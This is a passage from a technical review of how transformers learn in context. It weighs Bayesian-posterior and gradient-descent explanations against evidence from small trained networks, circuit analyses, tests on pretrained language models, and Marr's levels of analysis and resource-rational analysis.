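These results are evidence against the network running two complete mechanisms and mixing their outputs at the end. Between about 3 and 20 million prompts, both strategies influenced the answers, but the first layer set the balance between them. If a label then carries information about both its image and itself, the second layer would add the two matches before applying its softmax, which would combine the evidence much as adding log-odds does.

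The Markov-chain circuits for bigram inference and bigram retrieval also share parts. Both use the first layer to look at the previous state, and they differ mainly in whether the second attention layer searches for matches or takes an average. That layer has only one head, so a network between the two strategies cannot run both versions in full at once.

### One circuit for both predictors

The retrieval circuit can generalize by itself. Gibson and colleagues found that their stripped-down version, which cannot form an induction head, approached bigram inference when they trained it on enough chains. This required a task vector of about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition between ten states. When trained on few chains, the circuit memorized them, even if its task vector was long enough to hold all the transition frequencies.

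Forcing the second attention layer of the full transformer to average over the whole sequence rules out an induction head. All four strategies still appeared under this constraint when the hidden vectors were about 100 numbers long. Matching two different predictors therefore does not require two different mechanisms.

The same could be true of linear regression, where both predictors need only $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ from the prompt. A circuit that averages these quantities over the examples could pass them to a feed-forward network that computes either predictor, or something in between. Training could then move the output from one predictor to the other by gradually changing that final network. None of these studies looked for such a circuit in a regression transformer.

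### Separate mechanisms for successive predictions

The mechanisms separate most clearly in a task where they work at different positions in the prompt. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 2.42 million weights on sequences of points in five dimensions. Within each sequence, the same unknown rotation or reflection maps each point to the next. A prompt switches between several such sequences and marks each segment with a label. The labels change from prompt to prompt, so the network has to learn what they mean from the prompt itself.

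When an earlier sequence resumes, the network needs the label to predict the first point, because only the label shows which sequence it is. For later points, it could identify the sequence from either the label or the point it has just seen. The network learned to predict these later points sooner. Its ability to predict the first point appeared suddenly, after about 15 million training examples when the prompt contained one earlier sequence and about 25 million when it contained five.

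Daniels and colleagues then replaced the label with that of another sequence in the prompt. The error on the first point rose sharply, but later predictions hardly changed. They also built prompts in which all the sequences would be at the same point when one of them resumed, so that point no longer showed which sequence it was, though the label still did. The error on the second point rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, which is as bad as always answering zero. The network therefore relied on the label to predict the first point but mostly on the observed points afterward.

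The separation is incomplete. Late in training, a label that had not appeared earlier in the prompt also disrupted predictions of later points, as if the network had started learning a new sequence.

Daniels and colleagues looked for the two mechanisms in the network by searching for the smallest set of connections that could still make each prediction. The resulting circuits shared no connections.

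| Network | Connections | Error on the first point | Error on the second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first point | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second point | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit does much better on its own prediction than on the other circuit's, though both circuits are about five times less accurate than the full network. The search used a network from an earlier training run and only one arrangement of sequences, so the circuits might differ in other prompts.

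This is good evidence that a transformer can contain separate mechanisms for one task, but not evidence for a weighted mixture, since the mechanisms mostly operate one at a time. Daniels and colleagues also found that the language model OLMo-2 7B learned to continue a translation before it learned to start one from examples with uninformative labels, but in that case they compared only the outputs of its checkpoints.

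### Learning in order of complexity

The kernel theory describes a single function whose simple components appear before its complex ones. The Markov-chain networks partly fit this theory, because they used the frequencies of single states (unigrams) before those of pairs (bigrams). But they switched from unigram to bigram inference abruptly, and Gibson and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the induction head.

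An induction head needs attention to the previous state in one layer and matching in the next. Near the start of training, neither helps much without the other, so the loss stays almost flat. Small statistical biases in the sequences slowly strengthen both parts until they start to reinforce each other, and the loss drops. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which rewards attention to the previous state. The researchers' theory correctly predicted that removing this bias from a simplified transformer's training data would make that attention grow with the square of training time instead of linearly. However, their formula for when the loss drops failed for networks with rotary position encoding, which their main transformer uses.

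Kernel regression has no counterpart to this process. Its features are fixed, so learning one component does not build a part that another can use. It also has only one solution for a given kernel and training set, whereas transformers near the threshold ended up with different strategies depending on their random starting weights. In these tasks, the order of learning depends on how complex the function is, which parts are quick to build, and which are already there. The kernel theory may still describe the order of learning in regression, since it was developed for that task and an induction head has no obvious role there.

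The small size of these networks made the experiments possible. Gibson and colleagues could test all 23 connections individually, but the 12-layer network had so many connections that Daniels and colleagues needed an optimization method to search them. Large language models may contain many overlapping versions of such circuits.

Because the tasks also have known ideal answers, researchers know what to look for, but they can miss a strategy they did not think to include. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues tested for stored labels with prompts that still contained the correct label, attached to the wrong image, so the tests could not distinguish pure memory from choosing among the labels in the prompt. The later study found the difference only because it added a test without the correct label.

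## Tests on pretrained language models

The networks in the previous sections were mostly small, and researchers trained them directly on in-context tasks. Pretrained language models also learn in context, although they train on ordinary text, which is not organized into such tasks. Most tests on these models have examined one explanation at a time. Early tests looked for gradient descent, and a large recent study compared models' predictions with an exact Bayesian posterior.

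### The claim that GPT models perform gradient descent

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues argued that in-context learning is implicit finetuning. Finetuning means continuing to train a model's weights, here on the examples from the prompt. Their argument starts from an identity. When gradient descent trains a linear layer with initial weights $W_0$, it adds products of error signals $e_i$ and training inputs $x_i$ to those weights. For a new input $x$, the layer then gives

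$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i e_ix_i^\top\Big)x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and $x$ as the query vector. Dai and colleagues apply the identity in reverse. They drop the softmax and write the output of an attention head as

$$\Big(W_{\text{rest}}+\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)q,$$

where the sum covers the tokens of the examples and $W_{\text{rest}}$ covers the rest of the prompt. The examples then act like an update to a weight matrix, and Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

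The algebra is correct, but it holds for any keys and values, including those of a network with random weights. The sum is a gradient step only if the values are error signals for some loss, and the derivation doesn't identify such a loss. Von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, chose the values in their construction to produce a step on a specific loss.

The case therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text-classification datasets, four of them about sentiment or subjectivity. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they finetuned it on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, and updated only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then compared both versions with the original model answering without examples:

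- In-context learning gave the right answer on 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the queries that finetuning had corrected.
- The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, against about 0 for random changes.
- The two methods also ranked the example tokens somewhat similarly by attention, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21.

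The first result is weak evidence, because any two methods that work will tend to get the same easy queries right. The smaller model also averaged about 76% accuracy with in-context learning but only 64% with finetuning, so finetuning at best partly describes what the model does. The other two results show more similarity than random vectors would, but that is an easy baseline to beat.

### Untrained networks and the order of layers

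Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison for the smaller model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), using an untrained transformer as a better baseline. It cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the measure. They also tested a network that kept only the trained embeddings and normalization layers. The table shows their results averaged over five datasets.

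| Network | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalization only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The trained model did no better than the untrained one on attention outputs. It had a modest advantage on attention weights on average, though not on every dataset.

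The scores for attention outputs in this table are lower than those of Dai and colleagues because Deutch and colleagues corrected a flaw in the measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled every attention output to the same length before subtracting the original model's output. If both methods lengthen the output, rescaling leaves part of the original vector in both differences, which makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues show that, with rescaling, two unrelated random changes, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original output, have a similarity of 0.25. Without it, the trained model's average over all six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

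They also point out a structural difference, which they call layer causality. In a forward pass, each layer's computation depends only on the layers before it. In finetuning, the update to a layer also depends on later layers, because the gradient passes backward from the error at the output. A forward pass therefore has no obvious way to reproduce ordinary finetuning layer by layer.

To test whether this matters, Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token and learns only from its own error. The similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the variant scored higher only because its updates were larger.

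None of this refutes the results on linear regression. Deutch and colleagues stress that "gradient descent" in those results means fitting a small model, such as a line, whose weights exist only in the network's hidden vectors. Dai and colleagues made a much stronger claim, about gradient descent on the transformer's own weights.

### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to both versions. They note that experiments such as those of Garg and colleagues train a network on the same family of tasks used to test it, so its success doesn't show how in-context learning arises from training on ordinary text. They also examined the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B. If its token vectors had the layout of von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the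 key and query matrices would be zero, but the actual proportion is far lower. This second objection is weak, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden vectors would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

Shen and colleagues' main argument is that gradient descent on the average loss over all examples gives the same result in any order, while language models' answers change when the examples are rearranged. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more than those of copies finetuned on the same examples, even when the finetuning method was sensitive to order. Deutch and colleagues reply that taking one gradient step per example, as Dai and colleagues did, removes the contradiction in principle. But the size of the effect remains a problem, because Shen and colleagues' comparison included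 stochastic gradient descent, which can process examples in sequence.

Order sensitivity is also a problem for simple Bayesian accounts. When the examples are independent given the task, the Bayes-optimal prediction does not depend on their order, and neither does the prediction from ridge regression. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers ordinary documents could respond to order, because order carries information in text, but its posterior would not be the one that experimenters compute for the regression test bed.

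Shen and colleagues also compared the full output distributions on four datasets. They finetuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one layer, for 200 passes through one to eight examples. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between in-context learning and finetuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. However, finetuned models often overlapped little with each other when the learning rate or training time differed. The result therefore rules out only the finetuning methods they tried. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for a hidden model that gradient descent might be updating, and conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis. Even for linear regression, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls the idea of one gradient step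 per layer "still-debated".

### An exact posterior over small programs

The most extensive Bayesian comparison is *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026). To get an exact posterior, Ozelim and Zenil replaced natural language with a programming language with five instructions, which move left or right along a tape of bits, flip a bit, or begin or end a loop. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter and faster programs more prior weight.

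There is no noise, so Bayes' rule simply discards every program that contradicts an example. The probability of an output is its share of the remaining weight:

$$p(y\mid x,S)=\frac{\text{weight of programs that fit } S \text{ and give } y \text{ on } x}{\text{weight of all programs that fit } S}.$$

Suppose three programs fit the examples, with descriptions of 10, 12 and 12 bits, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. If the shortest program outputs 01 and the others output 10, 01 has probability $4/(4+1+1)=0.67$.

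Ozelim and Zenil tested language models on two kinds of task. In 120 induction tasks, the prompt contained up to eight inputs and outputs of a hidden program, and the model had to predict the program's output for a new input. In 300 continuation tasks, the prompt contained part of an output string, and the model had to predict whether the next symbol would be 0, 1 or the end. They ran 105 configurations of open models with 0.8 to 675 billion weights and of commercial systems, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. They could obtain usable next-token probabilities from only 81 configurations of 46 models, and for commercial systems they had to disable or minimize extended reasoning to do so.

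They scored each model's distribution so that the exact posterior gets 1 and the worst possible predictor gets 0. A model that typed 0, 1 or "end" at random with equal probability would score ½. Only one of the 46 models, gpt-oss-20b, reached ½. Yet after eight examples, average accuracy on induction was 62%, and the best models reached 92%. The exact posterior identified every answer after five examples. Among 32 models of known size, larger ones were more accurate (rank correlation 0.39), but size had no detectable relation to the score (0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.43).

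As examples were added, the models' answers also changed differently from the exact posterior's. Extra examples turned 13,702 of the models' wrong answers into right ones and 6,545 right answers into wrong ones. For the exact posterior, they turned 406 wrong answers into right ones and 46 right answers into wrong ones, and later examples corrected all 46. Of the models' wrong answers, 41% copied an output already in the prompt.

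### What a gap from the posterior can mean

The score depends on both the model's prior and how it updates on the examples, so a low score does not show that the model fails to update like a Bayesian. Ozelim and Zenil told the models that one fixed program had produced the data, but not which programming language it used or how probable each program was. A perfect Bayesian with a different prior over programs would therefore also differ from their posterior. Separating the prior from the updating would require telling the models the full set-up.

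A low score does not imply poor prediction, because the exact posterior itself predicted the test strings poorly. Ozelim and Zenil had selected strings to cover lengths from 3 to 8 evenly, whereas their prior gives substantial probability to shorter strings. On the actual next symbols in the continuation tasks, the posterior had an average log loss of 2.65 bits, compared with 1.59 bits for random typing, and 39 of 80 configurations predicted better than the posterior. Most of the models' distance from the posterior (89% in these tasks) came from predicting when a string would end. But when the researchers scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 configurations were farther from the posterior than random typing was.

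They also derived a test that needs no particular prior. Suppose that a Bayesian gives the true program a prior probability of $q$, and that the program's output is fixed. The probabilities it assigns to the successive symbols multiply to its probability for the whole string, which is at least $q$. Its total log loss therefore satisfies

$$\text{total loss}\le\log_2\frac1q,$$

however long the string is. A prior probability of 1/1,024 allows at most 10 bits. The models spent more than 10 bits on 87% of the strings and more than 20 bits on 39%.

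The 10-bit figure is weaker evidence against a Bayesian explanation than it seems, because encoding a string as random typing takes 1.58 bits per symbol, or 14.3 bits for the longest strings with their end marker. The 20-bit figure is stronger evidence, since it exceeds what random typing takes for any string in the test. But a Bayesian model could still lose 20 bits if its prior gave the true program less than one chance in a million, which is plausible for a model that has learned about every kind of text. With strings this short, the test can show how small that prior probability would have to be, but it cannot exclude a Bayesian explanation.

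### Why the controlled results do not transfer directly

A direct test of how the two explanations fit together would compare the same language-model outputs with both a Bayesian predictor and a gradient-based or ridge-like one. Such comparisons seem rare for pretrained models. None of the three studies of gradient descent included a Bayesian predictor, and Ozelim and Zenil did not include a gradient-based one. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict their networks' behaviour without access to the weights, but they needed formulas for both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor.

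Nobody can write down the memorizing predictor for a language model, because no list of its pretraining tasks exists. Web text isn't divided into tasks, and it is unclear whether translating English into French counts as one task or as thousands, one for each subject and style. Without a count of tasks, nobody can tell whether a language model is above or below the task-diversity threshold found in regression.

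The generalizing predictor is equally hard to specify, because it depends on the task distribution. Zhao notes that the right procedure may differ when the task prior includes transformations of natural language. Numerical prompts would not solve this problem, because even if ridge regression fitted a language model's answers to a regression problem, that would support both explanations equally, as it does for small networks.

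Not knowing the prior also makes it hard to tell whether a task is new to the model. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a small network only on sine waves and straight lines. The network could also predict gently sloped sine waves. The exact posterior made the same predictions by averaging sines and lines, so they don't show that the network had learned a new kind of function. Nobody could make this comparison for a language model, because its prior is unknown.

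Müller and colleagues also found that small networks depart from the posterior when the examples are improbable under the pretraining distribution. One network instead based its predictions on the nearest example. A strange prompt may have the same effect on a language model, so a mismatch with the posterior could mean that the assumed prior is wrong or that the model approximates the posterior poorly on that prompt. Further training after pretraining also complicates the tests, because a chat model is no longer trained only to predict ordinary text. In the two model families where Ozelim and Zenil could compare versions, instruction tuning lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.39 and from 0.45 to 0.31, though this mostly reflects predictions of when a string ends.

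Ordinary prompts mix recall of known tasks with learning of new ones. On one of Dai and colleagues' sentiment datasets, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples and 92.7% with them. The examples may have taught it something about sentiment, or only shown which familiar task and labels to use. Shen and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2023), who tried to separate these two effects.

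If the labels in the prompt are swapped, so that "positive" marks bad reviews, a model that only recalls the usual task will answer incorrectly. But a model that follows the swapped labels could have learned the new rule from the examples, or it could have recognized a pattern of reversed labels from its pretraining data. In the regression test bed, an experimenter can rule out the second possibility by drawing a task that was not in the pretraining set.

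## Whether the two explanations answer different questions

Most studies of language models tested one explanation and either treated the other as a rival or did not mention it. But both could be true, because Bayesian inference might describe what a network computes and gradient descent might describe how it does so. The distinction comes from cognitive science, where researchers have long studied minds whose behaviour looks Bayesian and whose workings are hard to observe.

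### What a cash register computes, and how

Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, because addition matches what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions mathematically define addition.

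The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits and carry when a column exceeds 9, or it could work in binary. The third level, implementation, is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure that the register carries out with wires and transistors.

Correct totals don't show which procedure a cash register uses, though mistakes sometimes do. For example, a clerk who adds 37 and 25 and gets 52 has probably forgotten to carry the 1.

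Marr did not think that the levels were fully independent, but he held that the problem alone determines the computational theory. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), a critique of using language models to explain how people process sentences, argues that a computational-level account has to state the goal, why that goal is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy. The Bayesian explanation meets this standard in the regression test bed, because the goal is low squared error on the pretraining prompts and the posterior mean achieves it.

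### Applying the levels to a trained network

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) argue that debates about machine learning repeat without being resolved partly because people argue at different levels of analysis. One of their examples is DQN, which learned to play Atari games. Its goal is to maximize reward, which the Bellman equation expresses mathematically. DQN uses Q-learning, one of several ways to solve that equation. A critic who says DQN doesn't really know what a ball is could mean that the goal should have included discovering objects, or that the network is a poor way to represent them, and these complaints call for different replies.

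Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this analysis concerns the learning process and leaves open what algorithm the trained network runs. The objection matters for in-context learning because gradient descent changes the network's weights during training and may also occur inside a forward pass. Daniels and colleagues, for example, support the link between gradient descent and Bayesian prediction partly with work in which stochastic gradient descent draws approximate samples from a posterior over weights. That work is about training and doesn't show that a forward pass takes gradient steps, or that such steps would give a posterior over tasks.

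In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) suggest starting the analysis of a language model from its training objective, since people wrote it and understand it. They cite McCoy and colleagues (2024), who reasoned that a next-word predictor should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Someone who assumed that the model's goal was to count would not have predicted this difference.

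### The argument that both can be true

Applied to in-context learning, the reconciling argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a network for low expected loss on its prompts.
2. The posterior predictive under the pretraining task prior has the lowest expected loss, so Bayesian inference names the ideal answer.
3. The network has to produce its answer by some series of operations in its forward pass.
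4. Gradient descent and ridge regression are ways to compute that answer, exactly or approximately, when the tasks are linear and Gaussian.
5. A network can therefore run such an algorithm and, by doing so, give the Bayesian answer.

Fan (2026) regards the two explanations as complementary, with the Bayesian one as the foundation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, a note dated September 16, 2026, takes the posterior predictive as the target of in-context learning and calls the results on gradient steps "algorithmic realizations of the Bayesian predictor".

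Fan also gives a reason to expect a task prior. Suppose that the examples within a task are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, and that the sequence could continue forever. A theorem of de Finetti, which Hewitt and Savage extended, then implies that the examples behave like independent draws from a hidden rule, with some probability distribution over rules. The theorem plays roughly the same role in the Bayesian account as the shoppers' expectations do in the cash register example. However, those expectations determine that the operation must be addition, whereas exchangeability guarantees only that a prior exists, not which prior it is.

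The note's support for step 4 is weaker. Fan cites Dai and colleagues among the rigorous analyses of gradient steps, although their derivation doesn't identify a loss that the steps would reduce. Fan also assumes a class of networks rich enough to approximate the Bayesian answer, which excludes the networks for which the argument is most doubtful. The note's experiments compare methods of further training Qwen3 models and don't test what happens in a forward pass.

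Another difficulty is that neither explanation belongs to only one level. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that Bayes' rule can specify the best answer to a problem or serve as a hypothesis about the steps someone takes to solve it. They warn that behaviour consistent with Bayesian inference is not evidence that those steps are Bayesian. In the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues, however, an internal vector seemed to represent the posterior over stored chains, so there the Bayesian explanation is a claim about the algorithm.

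Several procedures lead to the same ridge solution, so "the network does ridge regression" is mostly a claim about what the network computes rather than how. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) blurs this distinction by listing gradient descent and ridge regression together as algorithms that a transformer might select.

### What the argument does not settle

The argument works well when the algorithm reaches the ideal answer. In linear Gaussian tasks, for instance, gradient descent on the penalized error converges to the posterior mean. Someone who calls the network Bayesian and someone who says it runs gradient descent would agree about every output, and both could be right.

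The two explanations would disagree when the prompt comes from a slope absent from pretraining, which is the case that first set them apart. Distinguishing what a network computes from the steps it takes cannot remove this disagreement, because the network's answer is part of what it computes.

In such cases the argument does not determine which prior the network acts on. Step 2 takes the prior from the pretraining tasks, which yields the memorizing predictor, but the networks that Raventós and colleagues labelled "non-Bayesian" stayed near ridge regression. Switching to the full Gaussian prior would make the prediction agree with their behavior, but step 1 would then no longer explain why ridge regression is the goal.

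Step 4 can also fail. On short prompts, the gradient step of the best single linear-attention layer is much less accurate than the Bayesian answer, so using the Bayesian answer to predict the layer's outputs would give large errors.

Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model is still useful when a system only roughly matches it, because the departures show which behaviour needs an explanation at another level. For example, the linear layer's errors on rescaled inputs suggest a fixed preconditioner. But if one attributes every departure to the algorithm, no evidence can count against the Bayesian model. Fan comes close to this by treating the effects of example order as algorithmic deviations from a Bayesian model in which order doesn't matter. Those effects could equally mean that the Bayesian model is wrong, since order does carry information in ordinary text.

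### The best use of limited computation

Resource-rational analysis is also meant to predict departures from the optimal answer, by working out which algorithm would be best for a system with limited time, memory or processing power. Lieder and Griffiths argue in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) that such models can explain both the mind's impressive abilities and its apparent irrationality. The approach extends rational analysis, the framework behind Wurgaft and colleagues' fitted model, from choosing an answer to choosing the steps that produce it.

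Resource-rational analysis sits between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, as the subtitle of *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) indicates. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes this intermediate level as specifying which algorithms a reasoner should use, given the task's demands and the reasoner's limited resources. Marr had allowed for something similar, writing in the working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that the choice of algorithm depends on the problem and the available mechanisms.

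To make the idea exact, give each algorithm a total cost:

$$\text{total cost}=\text{expected error}+\text{price of computation}.$$

The resource-rational choice has the lowest total. The table applies this to the earlier case of one input variable and two examples, where each gradient step has its own best size.

| Gradient steps | Expected error | Total at 0.2 per step | Total at 0.1 per step | Total at 0.05 per step |
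|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | **0.729** | 0.629 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.790 | **0.590** | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.928 | 0.628 | **0.478** |

With a penalty of 0.2 per step, it is best to stop after one step, so a reasoner who stops there isn't making a mistake. The ideal answer is the same whatever the penalty.

A transformer's designer fixes its depth, so the model incurs no penalty for each layer it uses but cannot use more layers than it has. The theorem about the best single linear-attention layer is a resource-rational analysis of this kind, because it gives the lowest expected loss achievable with a fixed set of operations. The capacity hypothesis of Panwar and colleagues extends the same reasoning to deeper networks, where the set of available algorithms is much harder to describe.

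Limited precision could also help explain GPT-4's counting errors. Suppose the model's internal count favours 29 over 30 by only 3 to 1, while 30 occurs ten times as often in text. A Bayesian weighing both would give 30 a probability of 0.77. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has shown that GPT-4 has a count of that precision. But it illustrates how a limit on computation can make a prior matter in a task where a perfect counter would ignore it.

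But limits on the forward pass cannot explain everything. In Nguyen and Reddy's label-matching networks, the outcome depended on which mechanism formed first during training. An analysis of these networks has to include the resources used in training too, and the best use of those is much less clear. Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit parameters to the networks to include them.

### Priors chosen after the fact

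Psychologists argued fiercely about this sort of flexibility. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) object that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions until a model fits, and that this makes the models unfalsifiable. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds case studies in which several probabilistic models could be applied to the same task, but only some fitted the data, and the published fit sometimes depended on unprincipled post hoc choices.

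The objection applies directly to in-context learning. If a network answers the prompt 1 → 1.1, 2 → 1.8 with a slope of 0.60, it departs from the 0.895 predicted by the Gaussian prior of variance 1. But a Bayesian could still explain the answer by choosing a different prior. If the network expects only the slopes 0.5 and 1.5, with prior probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the posterior mean is 0.60. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 0.088 also gives 0.60. Calling the network Bayesian therefore rules out almost nothing when there is only one answer to explain.

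Limits on computation don't remove the problem if the analyst can choose them too. In the table of gradient steps, a penalty of 0.2 per step would make one step look optimal, 0.1 would make it two, and 0.05 three. An analyst who has already counted the steps can therefore choose a penalty that makes that number look optimal.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe how researchers use Bayesian models and do not compare the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis answer in a rejoinder that even a successful model is weak evidence for its prior, since a different prior and likelihood would quite likely have fitted the data just as well.

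Both sides have a point, and the regression example shows how far each one goes. The two priors fit the first answer equally well, but they commit the Bayesian to different answers on other prompts. Suppose that the next prompt contains each of the two examples five times:

| Account, fitted to the answer 0.60 | Slope predicted for the longer prompt |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, slopes 0.5 and 1.5 only | 0.50 |
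| Bayesian, Gaussian prior of variance 0.088 | 0.84 |
| One gradient step on the average error | 0.60 |

An experimenter who revises the prior after every prompt learns little from a good fit, because they can adjust the prior to match any result. If they fix the prior after the first prompt, their prediction for the second can turn out to be wrong, so a good fit is more informative.

Some behaviour fits no prior. As shown earlier, no fixed prior makes the posterior mean equal the result of four unpenalized gradient steps on both of two prompts with different inputs. This assumes the noise distribution is known. If the modeller could also change the noise from prompt to prompt, the conflict would disappear, so Bowers and Davis are right to include likelihoods in their complaint. In the regression test bed, the experimenter sets the noise, the tasks and the number of layers before training,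 which leaves the modeller little to adjust.

The record in that setting is mixed. Raventós and colleagues tried an intermediate prior, but it did not match their networks even after they tuned its width, so a prior adjusted after the fact can still fail. Wurgaft and colleagues made a risky prediction about the time to transience, which mostly held, but they adjusted their complexity measure in the three conditions where the prediction failed, which is the kind of step Bowers and Davis criticize.

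Explanations can be adjusted much more freely when they are applied to language models. DeepSeek's researchers reported that examples in the prompt can lower the performance of R1, a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning. Fan attributes this to a mismatch of targets, because the training rewarded answers to prompts without examples. If the examples had helped, the prior from ordinary pretraining could have been the explanation instead. Fan's proposed remedy, reinforcement learning on prompts that contain examples, would be a fairer test because Fan has specified in advance what should change the result.

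### Many algorithms for one answer

The learned-algorithm explanation has the reverse problem. Marr noted that even for a fixed representation, there are often several algorithms for the same process. Lieder and Griffiths go further, writing that infinitely many mechanisms can generate any given observation. So if a network's answers match ridge regression, it could have computed them with gradient descent, Newton's method, or a closed-form solution that inverts the matrix directly.

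The review *Context Collapse* (2026) groups gradient descent, ridge regression and "iterative curvature corrections" together as procedures that transformers can emulate. The 2023 survey reports the competing claim that transformers use higher-order optimization instead of gradient descent.

The best evidence of which method a network uses comes from prompts on which the methods make different errors. Take a noiseless prompt with two input variables, where the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. With a step size of 0.1, eight gradient steps recover 8% of the true weight in the flatter direction. Eight iterations of Newton's method, starting from the same step size, recover 92%, and a direct solution recovers all of it. A network that recovered 92% could not be taking eight plain gradient steps. It might still be taking 256 of them, which give the same answer as the eight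 Newton iterations, or running some other fast method that recovers the same fraction.

The claim that the network runs gradient descent also has to include a limit on computation. It rules out very little unless it specifies how many steps the network can take and with what preconditioner. The claim that each layer takes one gradient step with a fixed step size is much more restrictive, and the layer-by-layer measurements by Fu and colleagues are strong evidence against it for their 12-layer network.

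Marr notes that algorithms also differ in their sensitivity to small inaccuracies. An experimenter could test for this difference by disturbing a network partway through its computation. Gradient descent compares its estimate with the data at every step, so it corrects a disturbance. On the prompt 1 → 1.1, 2 → 1.8, with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, raising the slope by 0.4 leaves it only 0.05 higher three steps later than it would otherwise have been. If a network has already solved the equations directly and only carries the slope forward, the full 0.4 error should remain in the slope it uses to compute the answer. This test would require finding where the network stores its running estimate, and it would not distinguish gradient descent from other methods that correct themselves.
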